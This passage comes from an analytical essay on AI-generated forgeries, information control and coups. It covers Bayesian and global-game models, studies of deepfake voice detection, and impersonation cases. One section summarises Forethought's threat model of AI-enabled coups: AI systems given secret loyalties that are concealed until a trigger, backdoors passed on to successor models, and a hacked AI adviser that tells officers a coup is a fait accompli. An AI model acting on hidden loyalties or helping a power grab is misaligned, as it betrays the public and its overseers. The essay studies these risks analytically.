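The same teenager had also posted an AI-made video about the real coup attempt that failed in Benin that month. There is no sign that the video influenced anyone involved in the coup attempt. But it shows that people who want views will make coup videos during or just after real attempts, whether or not any plotter wants them to.

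### Does AI add much to ordinary misinformation?

The sceptical case about coups is part of a broader argument, made by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in 2023, that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Others had warned that AI would produce more misinformation, of higher quality, and tailor it to each reader. The three replied that more misinformation would make little difference, because demand limits how much people consume and most people consume very little. Higher quality would also matter little. Producers could already make convincing fakes but often did not bother, because an old photograph with a false caption is enough. They also saw little evidence that personalised messages persuade people much better than ordinary ones.

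The Ivorian rumour of May 2025 fits the paper's point about quality. Two years after the paper, people spreading false claims of a coup still relied heavily on old videos, even though far better tools were available.

Côte d'Ivoire's presidential election that October is harder to interpret. Aké, Anaky and colleagues (2026), in *Analyse de la manipulation de l’information et de l’ingérence menées depuis l’étranger*, describe an AI-generated image of a dense crowd in Abidjan that spread widely on Facebook, TikTok and X during an opposition march. Many accounts presented it as proof of what was happening, and Aké and colleagues conclude that it helped create the impression of an insurrection, which counts against the sceptics. But they also describe real pictures from Haiti and Madagascar that people passed off as Abidjan, and almost 7,000 copied posts in a single day that portrayed the country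 as in revolt. The study does not measure what the AI image added, or whether anyone behaved differently because of it.

Aké and colleagues also treat the false coup of May as an early sign of the larger campaigns around the election. If they are right, judging each hoax by whether it caused a defection that week could miss a slower effect: repeated rumours persuade people that the government is weak. In the regime-change model, that would lower the shared belief *z* before any plotter acts. Repeated rumours could also have the opposite effect, because officers who have heard five false reports of a coup will be slower to believe the sixth. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

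Two parts of Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument seem weaker for officers during a coup than for the public in ordinary times. Low demand protects people with little interest in political news, but during a coup everyone in a garrison wants news badly and may find little that is reliable. Old footage is also a poor substitute for AI when the audience knows the people involved. A viewer in Nairobi might take Gbagbo for Ouattara, but an Ivorian colonel would not. A synthetic video can show the right general in the right uniform, with the right voice. AI could therefore add more to a deception aimed at elites than to one aimed at the public, although how well anyone detects such videos is a separate question.

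### What a failed hoax in a calm country can show

The rumours about Ouattara and Macron, like the forgeries in Ukraine and India, involved governments that were not known to be facing a coup. Even a very persuasive forgery would probably have failed in those conditions.

In a stable country, forgeries change little partly because a coup is so unlikely to begin with. Suppose an officer there thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that a coup is under way on a given day, and sees a video that is 80 times more likely to appear if there is one. The officer's estimate would rise to about 0.8 percent. An officer who already had reason to put the chance at 30 percent would raise it to 97 percent after seeing the same video.

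Coordination widens the gap. In the worked example, elites believed the forgery, and it lowered their shared estimate of the regime's strength by half a point. Suppose another forgery lowers the estimate by as much in a country where elites start out convinced that the regime is strong, with a shared mean of 2. The regime's true strength is still 0.65, and the payoffs and noise are unchanged.

| | Shared mean *z* | Share joining without the forgery | Share joining after it |
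|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm country** | 2 → 1.5 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| **Country in crisis** | 0.5 → 0 | 44% | 82% |

If the calm country has twenty commanders who decide independently, there is a 63 percent chance that none of them joins after this powerful forgery. After a worthless one, the chance is 91 percent, so an observer will usually see no commander join in either case.

Suppose the observer initially thinks forgeries are as likely to be powerful as worthless. One failure in a calm country should lower the probability that they are powerful from 50 to 41 percent, and a second should lower it to 32 percent. If the forged appeals in Ukraine and India count as two more failures, it falls to 18 percent. A single failure during a crisis, in which fewer than 13 of the twenty commanders joined, would lower it from 50 to about 2 percent.

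The sceptics' evidence should count, but each case adds only a little, and the calculation probably overstates their combined weight. The four cases are not really independent, and France is surely much stronger than the regime in the example, so the absence of a French mutiny is even weaker evidence. The calculation also relies on forgeries being either powerful everywhere or worthless everywhere. A forgery might well be worthless in a calm capital but powerful in a divided one, and no number of failures in calm capitals would reveal that.

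Sceptics can reasonably answer that officers take more care in a crisis because mistakes then have worse consequences. This is the strongest part of their case, but a crisis also makes checking harder. In Abidjan, a journalist could refute the rumour by walking past the palace and seeing no tanks. During a real coup attempt, she might see tanks and still not know whether the general in the recording had changed sides.

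## The case that the main danger comes from those who already hold power

An incumbent can send officers a false report over the army's own network, under the name of someone they are used to obeying. The makers of the fake Ukrainian, Indian and French videos had no such access. An incumbent can also cut the lines officers would use to check the report, and call any recording that contradicts it a fake. On this view, AI and the doubt it creates will help presidents, defence ministers and the people who control advanced AI more than they help outsiders with a video generator.

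### What office adds to a lie

Officers trust official channels because they expect few forgeries there, so a lie sent through one is more persuasive than the same lie posted online. Cryptographic signatures don't protect against such lies, because a signature shows where a message came from, not whether it is true. They could even help the incumbent, because a dissenting colonel's unsigned phone video looks more suspicious when every official recording is signed.

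*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026) distinguishes suppressing information, which makes it harder or riskier to obtain and share, from producing it. Autocrats usually do both. During Yevgeny Prigozhin's mutiny in 2023, Russian broadcasters portrayed the mutineers as terrorists and traitors. Whether or not officers believed this, they could see that the broadcasters had not changed sides. Suppression often aims to prevent coordination. Talgatova cites work by King, Pan and Roberts, who found that Chinese censors prioritised posts linked to collective action, although later studies found that censors also remove criticism that does not call for action. Private media firms in Russia disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-regime messages or calls to mobilise, even without explicit government instructions.

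Cutting communications can backfire on a ruler. Like distrust of recordings, it makes elites' private information about the regime's strength less reliable, which helps the ruler only if elites already think the regime is strong. A blackout may also make the ruler look panicked.

Incumbents have a further advantage when they dismiss genuine evidence, because the official fact-checkers often work for them. In Ukraine and India, government bodies correctly declared videos fake. The same bodies could claim that a real recording of an unlawful order was fake, and officers used to relying on them would have little time to check the claim elsewhere.

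These advantages matter most in a self-coup, where the opponents still have to find one another. They do not guarantee success. In South Korea, for example, lawmakers voted down President Yoon's declaration of martial law within three hours.

### What a ruler lets allies know

The only real way a ruler's allies can punish a broken promise is to rebel. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that this threat sustains power-sharing, and that a ruler can undermine it by using privileged information about the government to misrepresent how much there is to share. Regular meetings in established institutions reduce the ruler's information advantage. Timoneda (2020) argues that parties and legislatures can also serve the ruler by helping to show the coalition how much support the regime has, which makes officers less likely to join a coup.

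Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, use a small model of censorship to show how far a ruler can shape people's beliefs when they know the ruler is doing it. They write about citizens, but the reasoning also fits a ruler's allies in a junta or politburo whose members act as one body. The ruler is strong with probability *s* and weak otherwise. The allies want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one, and they consider the two mistakes equally bad. If *s* is below one half and they learn nothing more, they remove the ruler.

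Before anyone knows whether the ruler is strong, the ruler designs the source from which the allies will find out, perhaps by choosing who runs the intelligence service. A source that always gave good news would be useless, because the allies would ignore it. The ruler does best with a source that reports strength whenever the ruler is strong, and also reports it with probability β when the ruler is weak. The allies act on good news as long as it is at least as likely to come from a strong ruler as from a weak one:

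*s* ≥ β(1 − *s*).

The ruler therefore sets β at *s*/(1 − *s*). If *s* is 0.3, a weak ruler gets a good report 43 percent of the time, and the ruler survives 60 percent of the time overall. Without the source, the ruler would always fall. The allies know exactly how biased the source is, and after a good report they see even odds that the ruler is weak. They act on the report anyway because it is the best information they have.

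This version leaves out the difficulty of coordinating, which would probably help the ruler further. An ally who doubted the report would still have to find out who else doubted it, and asking around is dangerous.

Controlling information also has a drawback for rulers, who need information themselves. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines Ronald Wintrobe's idea that repression can leave an autocrat less secure by hiding discontent. Egorov and Sonin give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who called a mass meeting in December 1989 to display his support and was visibly surprised by the crowd's anger.

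They also explain why rulers end up with poor advisers. Suppose a lieutenant has to judge whether a threat to the ruler is serious, and four threats in five are harmless. A competent lieutenant recognises most of the harmless ones, so a threat that still looks serious probably is, and changing sides is fairly safe. If the penalty for backing a failed challenge is 10, a lieutenant who cannot tell serious threats from harmless ones will change sides only for a reward above 40. One who recognises nine harmless threats in ten will change sides for any reward above 4 when a threat looks serious. A ruler who fears betrayal therefore prefers loyal but less competent lieutenants. Such a ruler could also be easy to fool with a forged report of a mutiny, because none of the lieutenants would be good at judging it.

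### Why a ruler who fears a coup may want a free press

*Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, 2021) shows that whether a dictator should silence the media depends on whom the dictator fears. Informed citizens may protest against a ruler, or to bring the ruler back after a coup.

A 2019 version of the paper models a ruler, an officer and a large number of citizens. The ruler is either good or bad, and everyone initially believes the probability of a bad ruler is *v*. Before learning which type they are, the ruler chooses how free the media will be, so they are choosing a media system rather than responding to a particular story. Free media reveal the truth, while silenced media reveal nothing. The officer then decides whether to attempt a coup. If the officer attempts one, citizens can protest to restore the ruler. If not, they can protest to remove the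 regime, including the officer.

Protesting is burdensome and works only if enough people join, so the citizens play a global game. Let *h* be the chance that they would restore a deposed ruler they knew to be good, which in this model equals the chance that they would overthrow a ruler they knew to be bad. They are less willing to do either when they are unsure. They restore a deposed ruler with probability *h*(1 − 2*v*) if *v* is below one half, and never do so if it is higher. If there is no coup, the regime is safe when *v* is below one half, and otherwise falls with probability *h*(2*v* − 1).

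Serving the ruler gives the officer a share *g* of what leading the country would. When *v* is below one half, a coup is worth attempting if its chance of success, 1 − *h*(1 − 2*v*), is greater than *g*. Rearranging gives

*v* > ½ − (1 − *g*)/(2*h*).

When *v* is one half or more, nobody would protest to bring the ruler back, so the officer always attempts a coup. With *h* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.8, the officer attempts one if the chance of a bad ruler is above 30 percent. The table gives the ruler's chance of keeping power with those values.

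| Chance that the ruler is bad | No coup threat, media silenced | No coup threat, media free | Coup threat, media silenced | Coup threat, media free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| **40%** | 100% | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| **70%** | 80% | 65% | 0% | 30% |

A ruler who fears only protest always does better without free media, as does one so popular that the officer would not dare to strike. In the middle row, at 40 percent, citizens think the ruler is probably good and would not rise up, but few would take risks to restore a deposed ruler, so the officer can strike with little resistance. Free media would expose a bad ruler, who would then fall, but they would also show that a good ruler is good, and the officer would leave that ruler alone.

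A ruler who can censor more selectively does better still. If the officer initially sees a 40 percent chance that the ruler is bad, the ruler's best policy is to let all the good news through and suppress the bad news about 64 percent of the time. Good news then lowers that perceived chance to exactly 30 percent, just low enough to deter the officer, and the ruler survives 86 percent of the time.

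The result changes if the officer knows the ruler's type, as a close colleague might. An officer gains more from removing a bad ruler, so citizens treat a coup as evidence that the ruler was bad, and fewer of them protest against it. The officer can exploit this by sometimes removing a good ruler too. Suppose the chance of a bad ruler is only 20 percent, and serving a good one is still worth 80 percent as much to the officer as leading. If the media are silenced, the officer attempts a coup against a good ruler 58 percent of the time, and the ruler's overall chance of survival is 47 percent, compared with 80 percent if the media are free. Boleslavsky and colleagues show that when the officer knows the ruler's type, full media freedom is best for the ruler whatever citizens initially believe.

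They illustrate the argument with Soviet history. The public learned of Nikita Khrushchev's removal in 1964 only after his allies had lost their positions and the plotters had replaced the palace guards. When plotters tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, the partly free media allowed his supporters to begin mass protests the same evening, and the coup failed. The contrast fits the model, though the Soviet Union had changed in many other ways by 1991, and the plotters of 1964 were the party leadership itself.

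A more serious limitation is that the model has only one officer, who can act alone. Real plotters have to coordinate, and free media can help them do it. Casper and Tyson found that protests had a larger effect on coups where the media were free, which suggests that free media could encourage plotters as well as deter them. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the ruler is more popular with the public than with the army.

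### Replacing the people who have to agree

In all these models the ruler needs other people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three ways a very small group, or even one person, could take power using systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

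Dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, resign or leak. AI systems that replaced them could be openly built to obey one person. This could happen without a plot, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to ask that military systems follow presidential orders. If the designers never decide what a system should do when an order is illegal, it may carry the order out. A war scare would give them less time to decide.

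Another risk is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the army or the public while working for somebody else, most plausibly an executive of the company that built it. Once AI does most of the work of developing AI, an executive could tell one generation of systems to hide the same loyalty in the next, and few humans would be able to notice. The army might eventually buy one of these systems. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a trigger appears, but Forethought wrote in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

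The third is exclusive access. Rising costs, faster progress by whoever is ahead, or a government decision to merge projects could leave one organisation with much better AI than anyone else. A few of its executives or officials might demand unrestricted use while everyone else had a limited version. They could use the unrestricted AI to plan a takeover, break into military systems or design weapons in secret. Unlike the loyal workforce, this does not require the army to have automated anything.

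Loyal AI would also spare rulers the choice between competent advisers and loyal ones. An AI adviser could be excellent at recognising a serious threat and still refuse to change sides, whatever it was offered. Rulers who depend on secret services for information have to share power and money with them, and AI surveillance could reduce that dependence.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, people who already hold power create the information shock. Most military personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few senior officers with exclusive hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and is a fait accompli. They then take the main government buildings without serious opposition from the army. This is an example of what Singh calls "making a fact", done through a system that officers consult because they trust it. A private answer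 from an adviser creates less common knowledge than a broadcast, but an officer who knew that everyone used the same system could guess that the others had received the same answer.

### How much coordination would still matter

In the two-officer game, if A commands loyal machines that can do B's part, A no longer needs to guess what B will do. A is still gambling, but the odds depend on the machines, so no message about B can change A's decision.

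Partial automation has a similar effect in the larger model. Suppose machines that never defect supply a share *a* of the force that keeps a government in power, and human elites supply the rest. If the government falls once it loses a share θ of its total force, the share of humans who must defect rises to θ/(1 − *a*). For the regime in the worked example, with a strength of θ = 0.65, the required share reaches 100 percent when machines supply 35 percent of the force. Beyond that point, the government survives even if every human defects.

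A forgery becomes ineffective well before then. The fully believed announcement could bring down regimes of strength up to 0.78, but if elites' shared beliefs are otherwise unchanged, it can no longer bring down this one once machines supply about 17 percent of the force. The forged defection that was so dangerous to an ordinary government would then have almost no effect, but neither would a genuine appeal to officers to refuse an unlawful order. This is not reassuring for people who worry about illegitimate seizures of power, because the refusal of soldiers and officials is one of the main obstacles to a self-coup.

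Information would still matter for a long time on the way there. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. In Singh's account, other forces often stay out because they expect the plotters to win. A small robotic force would need the same restraint from the human units around it. Officers would also have to guess who controlled the machines, and a false report that the president had taken control of the capital's drones could be as influential as a false report about the presidential guard.

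In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all three risks depended on AI much more capable than the systems of the time. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the limits of 2025 models are a poor guide to what will be possible in a few years. The loyal workforce and secret loyalty also require armies and ministries to hand over real authority to AI, which usually takes longer than releasing a new model. Human soldiers both made and stopped the attempts in Benin in December 2025 and Niger in August 2026. Heavy reliance on a single AI adviser seems likely to come before an army of robots, because officers can start asking a system for advice without anyone deciding to replace them.

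Incumbents' abilities with today's tools are more modest. They can produce false material cheaply, imitate popular support and bury unwelcome news under a flood of other posts. Talgatova concludes that researchers still lack a definitive account of how information control affects regime stability in the long run, and that their work has not yet kept pace with synthetic media.

### When nobody believes the ruler

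Control of information can be self-defeating. If officers know that a ruler can make the official channels carry anything, they have little reason to believe those channels, even when the news is true. Egorov and Sonin include this in their censorship model by assuming that with probability *t* the ruler can secretly change a report after it is written, and that a ruler who can do this will always change bad news to good.

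With *s* at 0.3, as before, a small chance of tampering (*t*) makes no difference, because the ruler can compensate by setting up a more honest source and still survive 60 percent of the time. This works until *t* reaches 43 percent. Beyond that point, the source suddenly loses its credibility, and even true good news no longer helps the ruler. If *t* is 50 percent, for example, good news is only 46 percent likely to come from a strong ruler even if the source itself never lies. The allies then remove the ruler whatever they hear, even if the ruler really is strong.

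Something similar happens to the ruler who needs good news to deter an officer. In the example where citizens put the chance of a bad ruler at 40 percent, the ruler survived 86 percent of the time if a bad ruler could pass for a good one in 64 percent of cases. If better forging tools raised the 64 percent to 80 percent and everybody knew it, good news would no longer deter the officer, and the ruler would survive only 14 percent of the time. A ruler could therefore be safer without the tools. Promising not to use them would not help much, since a bad ruler would make the same promise.

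Rulers often avoid this problem by choosing biased editors in advance instead of rewriting the news each day. Egorov and Sonin consider this a realistic way to commit to a known degree of bias. This is much harder to do during a coup, when a president has every reason to interfere with each bulletin and every officer knows it.

The evidence from ordinary propaganda is mixed. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Glaessel and Paula on East Germany in 1989, which found that viewers disapproved of censorship when they could use Western television to detect it. In a field experiment by Chen and Yang, uncensored internet access changed what people in China knew and believed once they took in the new information, but few looked for it on their own. Officers in the middle of a coup would certainly look for information, but whether they found any would depend on whether the telephones worked.

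A feared ruler also needs less credibility. The calculation above assumes that allies lose as much from rebelling against a strong ruler as they gain from removing a weak one. If they lose twice as much as they gain, they stay loyal if they see at least a one-in-three chance that the ruler is strong. Good news then keeps them loyal until the chance of tampering reaches 86 percent. A brutal government can therefore be caught lying far more often than a mild one before its officers act on their doubts.

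The objection is strongest when a ruler needs people to believe something, such as that the president is alive and the army has held firm. It is much weaker when the ruler only needs people not to act together. Disconnecting a telephone exchange works just as well on officers who distrust the government, and Talgatova notes that disinformation can silence people by making them give up on finding out what is true. An officer who believes nothing on the official network and can reach nobody outside it will probably stay in barracks. That may be all a president needs during a self-coup, provided the police and ministries keep following orders. But a president with rebel tanks outside the palace needs somebody to leave barracks and come to the rescue.

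## Whether elites believe forgeries and how fast they can check

When a president calls for help, a commander first has to decide whether the call is real. People who fear forged announcements expect some officers to believe a forgery long enough to act on it. Sceptics expect officers to discount it and phone someone to check. Those who worry more about doubt expect officers to discount genuine messages as well as forgeries.

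### People who know about the lying and people who don't

Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) models people who know that their government lies. Each citizen gets a private reading of the regime's strength, and the regime can secretly inflate all the readings, though this takes resources. Citizens allow for this, but they can't tell exactly how much to subtract, because the regime chooses how much to exaggerate based on its true strength, which only it knows.

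Suppose a regime wants as few citizens as possible to attack it, but incurs a penalty *c* for each unit by which it exaggerates its strength. If its true strength is θ, its apparent strength is *y*, and a share *S*(*y*) of citizens attack, the regime chooses *y* to minimize *S*(*y*) + *c*(*y* − θ). Because θ is fixed, this is the same as minimizing *S*(*y*) + *cy*, so every regime that lies aims for the same apparent strength. A citizen who sees that strength knows the regime is probably exaggerating but cannot tell a fairly solid regime from a fragile one, so some fragile regimes survive.

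Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, assume instead that citizens take what they see at face value, without correcting for propaganda from either side. Their model adds an opposition leader who can make the regime look weaker. A citizen's reading of the regime's strength is its true strength, plus the regime's propaganda, minus the opposition's, plus a random error. The model also has partisans who attack the regime regardless of what they see, and neither the regime nor the opposition leader knows how many partisans there are when choosing a message.

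Lukyanov and Makhmudova defend this assumption by arguing that it keeps the mathematics manageable and that polarised or overloaded people often don't ask where a message came from. They concede that it may overstate the power of propaganda. Their results on who lies are less clear than their summary suggests. They write there that a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda, but in the case they solve exactly, both sides lie equally at the tipping point and their distortions cancel out.

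The earlier worked example can show how much the choice of assumption matters. As before, *b* = *k*, σ = 1 and the shared mean is 0.5, but now suppose a deception makes the regime look one unit weaker in each elite's private reading and leaves their shared belief unchanged.

| What elites assume | What has happened | Critical strength θ\* | Share joining against a regime of strength 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
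| **No deception** | None | 0.50 | 44% |
| **No deception** | Deception | 0.77 | 80% |
| **Deception** | Deception | 0.50 | 44% |
| **Deception** | None | 0.23 | 13% |

Elites who correctly expect the deception subtract its effect from their readings of the regime's strength and act as they would have if nobody had lied. Those who take their readings at face value bring down a regime that would have survived. Elites who correct for a deception that never happened make an equally large mistake in the other direction, so a regime with a strength of only 0.35 survives when it would normally have fallen.

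Real officers don't know which row of the table applies to them. If deception occurs in half of all crises and officers always subtract half a unit, the critical strength is 0.64 when somebody has lied and 0.36 when nobody has. Discounting therefore makes forgeries less effective, as sceptics say, but it also makes officers underrate genuine messages.

Elites with very precise private readings can ignore a forgery that changes only the shared belief, but precision makes a deception more damaging when it corrupts the readings themselves. A hidden distortion of 0.2 raises the critical strength from 0.50 to 0.56 when σ is 1, but to 0.66 when σ is 0.1, because elites rely more on readings they think are precise. Lukyanov and Makhmudova similarly find that both sides lie more when citizens' private information is more precise.

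Neither assumption seems right for every message. An officer in a country that has seen several fakes is unlikely to take an anonymous Telegram video at face value, but might well believe a call that seems to come from a colleague of twenty years.

### How people reason about others in the laboratory

The citizens in Edmond's model work out what everyone else will infer from the same lies. Laboratory experiments suggest that most people don't reason this far, although the experiments below tested coordination without forged messages.

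In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had groups of 15 people play a version of Morris and Shin's currency-attack game. Some groups knew the exact state of the economy, while in others each person had only a private reading of it. In theory, the first condition allows several stable outcomes and the second only one. People in both conditions attacked when the economy looked weak enough, and the differences in behaviour were small, though those with private readings were somewhat more cautious. Baker and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Heinemann found only limited support for the theory's predictions about which outcome people reach.

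Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021), in *Information quality and regime change*, tested what happens when private information gets worse. They put 160 students in Norway into groups of ten and gave each student ten decisions in each of eight rounds. Each decision had a hidden number *Y* between 0 and 100. A higher *Y* meant a weaker regime, though the instructions used neutral language. Students who stayed out got 20 points. Those who attacked got *Y* points if enough of the group attacked, and nothing otherwise. Five attackers were enough if *Y* was 50, and three if it was 65.

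In half of the groups, students' private readings of *Y* could be wrong by up to 10 points, and in the rest by up to 20. Because successful attackers earn more when *Y* is higher, the theory predicts that students with less accurate information should attack at lower readings. In the first round, they instead needed higher readings than the other students before they attacked.

| | Errors up to 10 | Errors up to 20 |
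|---|---|---|
| **Lowest reading at which students should attack, in theory** | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| **Average cutoff in the first round** | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| **Average cutoff in a model of limited reasoning** | 34.8 | 40.2 |

The last row comes from a "level-k" model, in which people think only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else follows a simple rule, here attacking every time. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Helland and colleagues estimated that 22 percent of the students were at level 1, 56 percent at level 2, and 22 percent followed the theory fully.

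Level-2 players account for most of the reversal. They expect level-1 players to attack readily, so they are willing to attack too. But when readings are noisy, they are less sure that the others have seen similar numbers, so they attack less readily. In the fitted model, their cutoff rises from 33.8 to 42.7 when the errors double, while the cutoffs of the other two types barely change.

This evidence is suggestive but not very strong. With 16 groups, the reversal was significant only at the 8 percent level in a one-sided test, although the gap between theory and behaviour was clearer (3 percent, two-sided). The two treatments' cutoffs also moved closer together in later rounds. The level-k result depends on assuming that students dislike risk. Without that assumption, the model classifies 71 percent of them as following the theory. Even in the preferred version, students departed from their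 type's exact rule 94 percent of the time, though the model assumes these departures favoured the better-paying option.

Helland and colleagues cite Szkup and Trevino (2017), who found the same reversal in a two-player experiment and attributed this to people becoming more pessimistic about what others will do when they are less sure of the facts. Helland and colleagues also cite Kneeland (2016), who found that a model of limited reasoning fitted the data from the 2004 experiment better than the full theory.

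Coups probably resemble the first round of such an experiment more than the eighth, since few officers have been through several. If officers reason only one or two steps ahead, a public forgery loses some, but not all, of its power, because the publicity multiplier depends on people thinking about what others think. In the worked example, one step of such reasoning was enough for the believed forgery to bring down the regime.

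People may also rely on their own information more than the theory predicts. Heinemann and Camille Cornand found in experiments that people kept using their private signals even in a game where only matching everyone else mattered, which prevented full coordination. An officer who did the same would give less weight to a broadcast, forged or genuine.

The caution that Helland and colleagues observed matters more for the argument about doubt. If less reliable information makes people hesitate, a general loss of trust in recordings should make fewer people join risky action of any kind. This would protect governments from ordinary coups. But in a self-coup, resisting is often the risky choice, so the same hesitation would help the leader who is breaking the law. The participants were students playing for points, however, so the finding may not apply to colonels.

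### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Officers can discount a forgery because they notice something wrong with the recording or because they distrust the message regardless of how it sounds. Relying on noticeable flaws in the recording has become a poor defence.

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, a January 2026 paper, reviews earlier tests in which people tried to spot cloned voices. It reports accuracy between 60 and 80 percent in a large proportion of these tests, compared with the 50 percent that guessing would usually give.

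Knowing their generals' voices may not help officers much in spotting a clone. In one of these tests, researchers cloned the voice of a professor the participants knew, and the participants recognised the clone as fake in only 37 percent of cases.

A cloned voice can convince even people who are fairly good at spotting AI. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that cloned the voices of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker in about 80 percent of trials, but correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time.

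People have become more likely to mistake real voices for fakes. In a 2021 study, 472 participants classified recordings with 72.8 percent accuracy. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) finds that accuracy on genuine audio has since dropped from 72.7 to 64.1 percent, while accuracy on fake audio has barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent. Fakes from commercial systems and from systems built like language models were the hardest to detect, with accuracy of 61.3 to 65.9 percent. Accuracy improved with practice, and self-rated experts scored about four percentage points higher than everyone else.

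These figures imply that listening to a recording gives only weak evidence of whether it is genuine. If an officer initially thinks a message is equally likely to be real or forged, and judges by ear with the accuracy found in 2026, the officer should put the chance that it is genuine at 69 percent if it sounds real and 34 percent if it sounds fake. Nine officers who judged independently and then voted would recognise a genuine recording about 81 percent of the time, but their mistakes would probably overlap, because some fakes fool almost everyone.

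Labels may not help much either. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, and labels about where a recording came from had no overall effect on their accuracy. Yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising what it meant.

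*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports that people are considerably less accurate than specialised detectors, and that large language models prompted to look for forensic clues can match people but not the detectors. However, detectors often do much worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, and found that a standard measure of performance was 50 percent lower for video and 48 percent lower for audio than on older tests. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large study in which people and detectors tended to fail on similar kinds of fake. Detectors may therefore be least useful for the recordings that officers find hardest to judge.

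These tests probably understate how well an officer could detect a forgery in practice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most of them use short clips of neutral or scripted sentences without any context. An officer who receives a general's order may know where the general is supposed to be, how the general usually gives orders and whether this one makes sense. But test participants know that some of the recordings are fake, a warning that an officer answering the telephone usually doesn't get.

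### Impostors who contact officials

In June 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable that *The Washington Post* reported in July, the impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal with a display name resembling a State Department email address. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them and sending one a text message with an invitation to talk on Signal.

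The department warned its diplomats on 3 July, more than two weeks after the impostor set up the account. Public reports do not explain who first realised the messages were fake. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated, but the impostor still sent a cloned voice directly to people who conduct foreign policy.

Avatier's *Deepfake voice* quotes an FBI notice from May 2025 warning of text messages and AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior US officials. They tried to build a relationship with their targets before gaining access to the targets' personal accounts. That same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that somebody had impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some people who took the calls thought the voice sounded like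 hers. Some became suspicious when the caller asked questions about the president that Wiles should have been able to answer.

In September 2024, Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, spoke on a video call to someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin grew suspicious when the caller asked politically loaded questions, including one about firing long-range missiles into Russia, and ended the call. The State Department then confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

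In both cases, the voice was good enough, but the targets caught the impostor by what was said. This supports the sceptics, because officers and ministers know a great deal about how their colleagues behave. But these impostors wanted long conversations, which gave their targets time to notice something odd, whereas a short order gives a listener much less evidence to judge by.

Fraud cases show that people sometimes fail to check for forgeries even when a great deal of money is at stake. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*, describes a man who lost US$3.8 million after a Zoom call with a fake version of Singapore's prime minister. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* recounts how an employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million after a video conference with a fake chief financial officer. We can't infer from these cases how often such attempts succeed, because failed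 attempts rarely make the news.

### Why a private forgery is different

The impostors who imitated Rubio, Wiles and Kuleba contacted people privately, while the makers of the fake Zaluzhnyi videos wanted as many soldiers as possible to see them. A private forgery doesn't create common knowledge, so the recording in the worked example failed when each member of the elite thought nobody else had seen it.

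In the two-officer game, a forgery that only A sees could persuade A that B will join. A then acts alone and loses *k*, which would probably ruin A without bringing down the government.

Deceiving several people separately is also difficult. If a coup depends on three commanders, and each independently has a 40 percent chance of believing a private forgery, the chance that all three believe it is about 6 percent. The chance is even lower if they talk, because one who discovers the deception can warn the others.

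Private forgeries are harder to correct, though. A general impersonated in a viral video soon hears about it and can deny it to everyone at once, but may never find out about a faked phone call to one colonel. That deception can last until the colonel contacts the general by another route. Journalists, fact-checkers and anyone who knows that the general is somewhere else can also expose a public forgery, whereas the target of a private one has to notice the problem alone.

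A forgery sent privately is most dangerous where a single officer controls the troops around the presidential palace, because the government's safety may then depend on whether that officer calls someone to check it.

### How long corrections take

A forgery can affect a coup only if officers act before they learn the truth. The table compares how long some well-known forgeries and rumours took to correct with how long some power struggles lasted.

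| Event | Measured from and to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake Zelensky surrender, 2022** | Hack to Zelensky's reply | Same day |
| **Fake Zaluzhnyi appeal, 2023** | First video to official statement | By the next day |
| **Côte d'Ivoire rumour, 2025** | First posts to official denial | 3 days |
| **Fake coup in France, 2025** | First post to removal | About a week |
| **Fake Rubio messages, 2025** | Account opened to warning cable | More than 2 weeks |
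| **Berlin, 20 July 1944** | Bomb to radio announcement | An afternoon |
| **Moscow, August 1991** | Takeover to collapse | 3 days |
| **Seoul, December 2024** | Martial-law address to Assembly vote | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| **Benin, December 2025** | Broadcast to official statement that it had failed | Less than a day |

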